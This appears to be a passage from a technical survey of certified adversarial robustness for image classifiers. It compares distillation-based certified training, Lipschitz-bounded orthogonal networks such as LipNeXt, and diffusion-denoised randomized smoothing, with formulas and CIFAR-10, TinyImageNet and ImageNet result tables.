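An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the right label's lead grows, so training always rewards a larger lead. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the ideal lead of "cat" over "dog" is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. One of their comparisons implies that the softer target and the teacher's robustness both matter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 34.8% with CC-IBP, which has no teacher,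 35.4% with AD-CERT and an ordinary teacher, and 35.9% with AD-CERT and an adversarially trained teacher. These differences are small, and CC-IBP's loss also differs in other ways.

### How much certified training has improved

Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with published results, choosing strong versions of the earlier methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
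|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
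| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

Mixing attacks with bounds improved results substantially at the two smaller radii. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 8 to 9 percentage points higher than plain IBP's, and its clean accuracy is 12 to 13 points higher. MTL-IBP had already achieved most of the gain in certified accuracy, and distillation has mainly improved clean accuracy.

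Of the two distillation methods, AD-CERT has certified accuracy 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-Dist's, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, AD-CERT led by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Most of that lead comes from a weaker CC-Dist, because their version certified only 59.8% of the images, against the 64.6% that De Palma had reported. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

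At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 35.28% with plain IBP to 35.84%, or 56 more images out of 10,000, although clean accuracy has improved by 5 points. A large α works best at this radius, which suggests that certified accuracy has risen so little because a verifier can certify only networks that stay close to what IBP training produces.

SortNet does much better there, with 40.39% certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT. Its designers built it from ℓ∞ distances instead of ReLUs, so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. At the smaller radii, SortNet falls behind by 8 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 10 on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and suggests trying distillation on networks like SortNet.

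## Networks built with limited sensitivity

SortNet is one of a family of networks whose designers fix the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If f(x) is the list of scores that a network gives to image x, the constant is the smallest L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. SortNet limits ℓ∞ changes, but most work of this kind uses the ℓ2 norm on both sides, as the rest of this section does.

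### The certificate

Let M be the margin, the lead of the highest score over the next. By the theorem that Brau and colleagues put at the centre of their tutorial, no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. The √2 is there because two scores can move at once. Suppose the margin is 0.8 and L = 1. The shortest route to a tie is for the top score to fall by 0.4 while its rival rises by 0.4, which moves the list of scores by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. With a constant of 1, the image has to move at least as far, so the certified radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57, or about 144/255. (For ℓ∞ changes, a factor of 2 replaces √2.)

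One forward pass gives the scores, and a subtraction and a division then give the certified radius. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) ran certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, less time than α,β-CROWN can take on a single CIFAR-10 image.

A large margin M does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network has L = 1 and a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST* that rescaling the scores changes M and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Designers therefore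 usually fix L at 1 and train for large margins.

### Why the layers should be orthogonal

An ordinary feed-forward network also has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes. The constant of a layer with weights W is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen an input. The constant of a ReLU is 1.

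The product is a valid upper bound but is usually too loose to be useful. For example, one layer might double the first of two values and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the product is 2²⁰, or about a million, and a margin of 0.8 would certify a radius of only 0.0000005. The product equals the true constant only if every layer stretches the signal most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most, which rarely happens.

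Training has a large effect on a network's Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two simple CIFAR-10 networks that were both about 45% accurate. Under a rescaled version of the spectral norm, the network whose weights were limited during training had a bound of 15.2, while the other had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with limited weights was also harder to fool.

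For any stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly the constant of the whole stack. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It then leaves the length of every input unchanged, as a rotation does, so it stretches no direction more than any other. Scaling down each ordinary layer until its constant is 1 would also bring the product to 1, but most directions would shrink at every layer, and this would shrink the margins. ReLUs have a similar drawback because they discard negative values. Many of these networks use MinMax instead, which sorts the values in pairs and so loses none of them.

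### Keeping them orthogonal during training

After an ordinary gradient step, an orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies, which impose the limit in the loss, the network or the optimiser.

The oldest remedy adds a penalty to the loss,

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

where the right-hand side adds up the squared deviations from orthogonality. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the layers end up only nearly orthogonal, and a certifier has to work out their actual constants. This leaves room for error. The standard method, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius.

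Reparameterization instead computes W from a freely adjustable matrix θ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is the Cayley transform:

$$W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}, \qquad A = \theta-\theta^\top$$

For a two-by-two matrix A with 0.5 and −0.5 off the diagonal, W is a rotation by about 53 degrees, with entries of 0.6 and ±0.8. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ without restriction. The drawback is extra computation, because every training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it for every layer. For convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, several methods also need a Fourier transform in each layer. BRONet, whose certified and attacked accuracies appeared earlier, is of this type.

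The third approach changes the update rule so that W never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(W^\top G - G^\top W\big)\Big)$$

with η for the learning rate. The matrix in the inner brackets equals minus its own transpose. The exponential of any such matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. This leaves no formula inside the network to differentiate through, but Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolutions.

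### Losses that ask for margins

A network with a constant of 1 can still produce certificates close to zero. To count towards certified accuracy at radius ε, the right label must lead by more than √2·L·ε. With L = 1, that is 0.20 at 36/255 and 1.41 at a radius of 1. A common loss builds in this requirement:

$$\ell = t\cdot\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{f(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\Big),\,y\Big)$$

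The offset m, typically √2·L·ε, is subtracted from the right label's score before that score is compared with the others (e_y is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others). With an offset of 0.2, an image on which the right label leads by 0.1 is treated as if that label trailed by 0.1.

The temperature t determines how much the loss still falls when an already large lead widens. Suppose there are two labels and the lead already exceeds the offset by 0.3. Widening the lead slightly reduces the loss by 0.002 times the increase at t = 0.05, and by 0.43 times the increase at t = 1. A high temperature therefore raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

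Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by t has the same effect as lowering the Lipschitz constant L, so t and L are one setting. Their method chooses it by calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. After each pass through the data, it lowers the constant if the network is overconfident on held-out images and raises it if the network is underconfident. The constant settled at the same level from four different starting values. This removes the need to search for a value, but the best-calibrated network may not have the highest certified accuracy at the radius a user cares about.

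With many classes, it matters which rivals the loss pushes away. On TinyImageNet, with its 200 classes, Hu and colleagues found that the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images early in training, so work against one rival could undo work against another. Their EMMA loss acts on all of them at once:

$$\ell_{\text{EMMA}} = -\log\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_i \exp\big(f_i(x)+\varepsilon_i K_i\big)}$$

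K_i is the maximum change in the gap between the scores for label i and the correct label per unit of change in the input. The radius ε_i is the radius the network can already certify against label i, limited to between 0 and ε. Training therefore focuses first on classifying images correctly, and the required robustness increases as the network improves. Compared with an earlier loss on the same network, EMMA raised certified accuracy by more than one percentage point on TinyImageNet but by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

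### Attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, don't fit this scheme. They treat an input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products between tokens. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

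A simple case shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers x, s and −s, and let the weight x gives each token be proportional to e raised to the product of x and that token. At x = 0 all three weights are equal and the weighted average is zero. If x rises slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and the average changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as the other two tokens move further apart.

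If the tokens stay within a fixed range, attention's Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on that range. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses attention layers whose constant is 1 only on a bounded set of inputs. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot products with squared distances, which makes the constant finite for all inputs, though their ℓ2 bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, can also make the constant very large because it divides by the spread of a token's values, which can be close to zero.

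So far, certified results for networks with attention have been poor. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists a vision transformer with distance-based attention that has 75.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. The paper's own network, which replaces attention with a simple shift of values between neighbouring positions, has 71.8% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern. They certified 56.6% with a Lipschitz form of attention, 63.3% with fixed mixing weights in its place, and over 66% with their convolutional network. They attribute the lower result for attention to its loose bounds.

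Limiting sensitivity greatly reduces accuracy in language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. They could match the unrestricted model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for a useful certificate. The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, because the largest internal value they saw on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

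### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, from January 2026, keeps the transformer's habit of stacking many identical, simple blocks but leaves out attention. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, designed it to remove the computing bottleneck that had kept most certified networks below about 100 million weights. The network holds a grid of positions, each with a list of values called channels. One block does the following:

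1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and as many down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add an offset b.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest alone.

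As a formula, with p for the position numbers, S for the shift and σ for the last step, a block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p)) + b\big)$$

Adding the same fixed numbers to two inputs doesn't change their difference, the shift only rearranges values, and the orthogonal matrices preserve length, so none of these steps changes the distance between the inputs. Taking absolute values can reduce that distance but never increase it. The whole block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

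There are few alternatives to shifting for combining neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

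The update rule given above keeps the matrices R and M orthogonal. Its matrix exponential is slow to compute, but the steps in a large network are small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough. The remaining errors add up, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Omitting this repair lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 points.

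These operations also work in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need higher precision. On the same hardware, an ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion weights and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. Low precision could undermine the guarantee, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three small, normally trained networks for certificates that rounding makes false. The search found some in 16-bit arithmetic, at radii of up to 0.009. In 32-bit arithmetic, a search at the usual radii, which are at least 0.14, found none among the test images. LipNeXt is far larger than these networks, so its rounding errors would need a separate check.

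The following results use no generated data.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
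| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt has slightly higher certified accuracy than BRONet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, and the lead grows with the radius. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raises its certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowers it at the two larger radii. Even larger versions gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this loss to robust overfitting on a small dataset and remedy it with generated images.

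### The price of a larger radius

ImageNet has enough real images for larger networks to improve results. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, using training radii of up to 1.5 times the target. Their 2023 network, LiResNet, had produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | Trained for 36/255: clean | certified | Trained for 1: clean | certified |
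|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 0.1 billion | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

When the radius increases about sevenfold, from 36/255 to 1, the two-billion-weight network loses 16 points of clean accuracy and nearly 19 points of certified accuracy. The share of its correct answers that come with a certificate also falls, from 72% to 55%. Doubling the number of weights recovers little of this loss, adding only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger.

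The larger radius is harder to reach when there are many classes. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues compared training on 100 ImageNet classes with training on all 1,000. The additional classes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points and the certified network's by about 30. Every pair of classes needs a gap of twice the radius between them, and more classes mean more boundaries to keep away from the images.

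Even a radius of 1 is small for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The picture has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spreads a change of length 1 evenly across them can move each value by only about two thirds of 1/255.

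## Guarantees from random noise

Limiting a network's sensitivity does not require special layers. If a program adds random noise to an image many times and takes a vote over the network's answers, the voting classifier has limited sensitivity even if the network does not. This method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an ℓ2 radius the vote can guarantee, and most later work follows their procedure. To certify an image x with a base classifier f:

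1. Make 100 copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Classify the copies with f, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies, classify them, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute p, a lower confidence bound on the share of votes that the candidate would get from unlimited copies. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is too high at most once in 1,000 times.
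4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. Because p is a lower bound rather than the observed share, more votes give a larger radius for the same observed share. If 90% of the votes go to the candidate, the certified radius is about 0.56 with 1,000 votes and about 0.63 with 100,000. Step 2 needs new copies because reusing the votes that selected the candidate would overstate its support.

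### Why the vote is stable

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the cloud by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the vote cannot change.

To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues assume only that f gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud. The most harmful f of this kind gives wrong answers on the copies that lie furthest in the direction of δ, because the move makes those copies more common. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the cloud towards this surface lowers the winning label's share to

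$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the vote. The label loses its majority only when the centre of the cloud reaches the surface, and the formula for R follows from this condition.

R is the largest radius that can be certified from p alone, because if the base classifier has this flat boundary, the vote flips just beyond R. For a real network, the vote may be stable much further out. Other researchers soon published a Lipschitz form of the theorem, in which applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's share of the vote gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore provides a Lipschitz bound for any network, without the need for specially designed orthogonal layers.

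### The cap on the radius

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More votes raise the cap very slowly:

| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |
| 24 million | 5.0σ |

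The practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, but this hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and p falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

### Preparing the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if that classifier recognises noisy images, which an ordinary network is not trained to do. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same amount of noise as in the vote. Later methods added adversarial training or rewarded the classifier for giving consistent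 answers across noisy copies of an image.

A second approach is to remove the noise and then use an ordinary classifier. Salman and colleagues (2020) did this with denoisers trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced these with a public diffusion model. Here the generative model contributes to robustness at prediction time, whereas in adversarial training it supplied extra training images.

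After t noising steps, a diffusion model's image is √α_t times the original plus noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls as t grows. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image. To match the two, the program finds the step t at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. Diffusion models usually take colour values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 1 becomes 1 on theirs, and the matching step is the one with α_t = ½. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image, the classifier labels it, and the label counts as one vote. Denoiser and classifier together make up the base classifier f, so the theorem applies without any change.

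Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once per copy. Each further step would add a little new noise, and over many steps the model generates details that may belong to another class. One step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original. A sampler that adds no new noise can do better than a single step. At the heaviest noise, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

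Diffusion models also denoise better than models trained for a single noise level. In tests at σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that level, and 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range of noise.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For each method, these figures use whichever noise level certifies the most ImageNet images at the given ℓ2 radius.

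| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Best earlier result of any smoothing method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Purpose-built denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

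The diffusion denoiser was 14 points ahead at the smallest radius but 10 points behind at the largest, where the images are very noisy and it more often generates the wrong content. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy is 54.3%, more than double LipNeXt's deterministic 22.4%. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because its classifier was pretrained on a larger dataset than ImageNet.

Carlini and colleagues tested their approach on CIFAR-10 with and without outside data. A standard network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on denoised images had a certified accuracy of 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. A transformer pretrained on a large outside dataset and fine-tuned the same way reached 65.5%. The best earlier methods had reached 60.4% without extra data and 63.4% with it. At a radius of 1, however, several earlier methods had higher certified accuracy than both diffusion systems.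 The best of them reached 39.8%, compared with 36.4% for the better diffusion system.

A single noise level suits some images better than others. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the level depend on the image. An attack could then change the chosen level, but the theorem assumes the same noise before and after the attack. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the level stays constant throughout the certified region. To certify that it does, they train a second network to choose the level and smooth that network too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

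Sun and colleagues compare this system on ImageNet with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise.

| Method | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
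| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing's advertised 17.1% gain at radius 1 is relative to Multiscale and amounts to 7 percentage points. It is not the best method at any radius in the table, but one system works at all of them. Fixed noise of 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2, because its cap is 1.6 with the 10,000 votes used here. A fixed noise level with the 2022 method remains a strong choice for anyone who cares about only one radius. The fixed-noise figures are a few points lower than Carlini and colleagues reported, so small differences between papers mean little.

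*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tries to make many-step denoising certifiable. It treats each step as a noisy measurement of the input and adds up the effect of all the steps using tools from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting what an output reveals.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) It also reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Besides counting votes, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation near the image and calculates how noise passes through that approximation. This can overstate the winning label's share, but the theorem requires a true lower bound on that share. Without a proven limit on the approximation error,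 the 76.1% is better read as an estimate than as certified accuracy in the strict sense.

### What the guarantee covers and costs

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so as many as ten in 10,000 could be wrong on average. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing the risk takes many more votes. The first objection depends on whether a user insists on absolute certainty. The second seems overstated, because lowering the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 100,000 votes, reduces the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. In the example with 90% of the vote, the radius falls only from 0.632 to 0.628.

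The certificate belongs to the voting classifier. The base classifier on its own may be as easy to fool as any other network, so a company that certified the vote and then deployed the base classifier to save computing would have no guarantee at all. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, found a similar mismatch in smoothing for models that predict a number, such as a steering angle. Earlier certificates limited how far the smoothed prediction under attack could be from the base model's prediction, although users see only smoothed predictions. Their certificate limits the change in the smoothed prediction itself. If the base model's outputs under noise have variance C, the smoothed output changes by less than a tolerance τ within the radius

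$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\big(1+\tau^2/C\big)}$$

When the tolerance equals the standard deviation of the noisy outputs, the radius is 0.83σ. Measuring how steeply the smoothed output changes at the input gives a larger radius.

Even the voting classifier can't be computed exactly, because that would take unlimited votes. In practice, a program takes a finite sample of votes and abstains if the result is too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this without invalidating the certificate. A change just inside the certified radius may leave the right label with barely more than half the vote, and the program will then usually abstain.

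Brau and colleagues name the computation needed for each prediction as a main obstacle to using smoothing. A prediction from 100 votes took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but certifying one image took 110 seconds. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system handles 825 noisy copies a second, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level would take one processor two weeks. Choosing the noise level separately for each image adds another 60%.

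For this reason, most ImageNet results come from small samples of the test images. Cohen and colleagues used 500 images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 therefore has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, larger than many of the differences between competing methods.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it has the same spread in every direction. Changing all d colour values by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For the example ℓ2 radius of 0.64, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.42/255 on an ImageNet picture of the usual size.

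Another kind of noise might have avoided this loss. Two papers from February 2020 showed that the room for improvement is small. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any noise that treats all colour values independently and alike. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the values. The sum of many independent noise terms is close to Gaussian whatever the individual terms look like, so for this classifier no choice of noise is much better than Gaussian. With two labels and a winning share of p, the ℓ∞ radius can be at most

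$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p)}}$$

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73/255 on ImageNet, about 1.7 times what Gaussian noise already certifies.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed the noise on different values to be related. Noise can protect every possible base classifier only if the noisy versions of the image before and after the attacker's move are hard to tell apart. The longest moves within a given ℓ∞ radius go to the corners of a box. At least d/2 of these moves can be at right angles to one another, and the noise must be wide in all those directions at once. They conclude that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise on nearly every colour value must grow in proportion to d. Certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is therefore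 close to the best that smoothing can do.

These results hold for any base classifier and don't establish how much noise it can handle. Cohen and colleagues point out that classifiers can handle more noise in larger pictures. If a picture is four times as wide and high but shows no new detail, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier could then handle four times the noise, which would exactly offset the loss from the extra pixels. But the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with resolution when σ stays fixed, as it does in most experiments.

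*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), an unrelated method despite its name, uses lower dimensions more directly. It smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to derive an ℓ2 radius for the full image.

The practical effect of the √d factor depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues' best system certified 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at 2/255, about the same as AD-CERT's 65.1%. Its clean accuracy is 91.2%, compared with 79.2% for AD-CERT, but it used outside data and its certificates are probabilistic. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and Sun and colleagues' system certifies about 9% of images, compared with 40% for SortNet.

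## Generated data in certified training and the gap that remains

Generated images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' largest network by nine points, measured under attack. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images also improve provable robustness. They trained four network designs with built-in limits on their sensitivity to input changes, two for ℓ∞ changes and two for ℓ2 changes, on CIFAR-10 and Wang and colleagues' generated images. Each epoch used 30% real images and 70% generated ones, drawn without filtering from a pool of one, five or ten million.

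At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from the published 40.39% to 41.78%. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, LOT, a network of orthogonal layers, reached 69.05%, about four percentage points above the best earlier deterministic result.

The size of SortNet's gain depends on the baseline. The team's own SortNet run on real images reached 39.72% certified accuracy, so the generated images added about two points. SortNet normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy to 37.44% with real images but raised it slightly with generated images, from 41.32% to 41.78%. The paper's headline gain of up to 5.28 points compares two versions without dropout, so it partly reflects the accuracy lost by removing dropout from the run on real images.

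Later ℓ2 networks gained more. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same design trained with and without generated images.

| Network | Radius | Real only | With generated | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% | 3.3 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% | 2.1 |
| LiResNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.9 |
| LOT | ℓ2 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% | 4.5 |
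| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | ℓ2 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
| BRONet | ℓ2 36/255 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |

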